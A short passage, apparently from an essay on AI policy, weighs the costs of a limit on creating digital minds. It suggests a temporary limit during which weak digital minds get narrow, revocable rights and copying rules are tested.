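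A limit can still work after a small breach if inspectors find the illegal project and shut it down before it succeeds. But a limit might also delay cures and, if digital minds can be happy, would prevent all the lives they would have had. These losses would be much smaller if the limit were temporary. While it lasted, people could give a few weak digital minds narrow rights, test rules on copying, and withdraw the rights if the rules failed.
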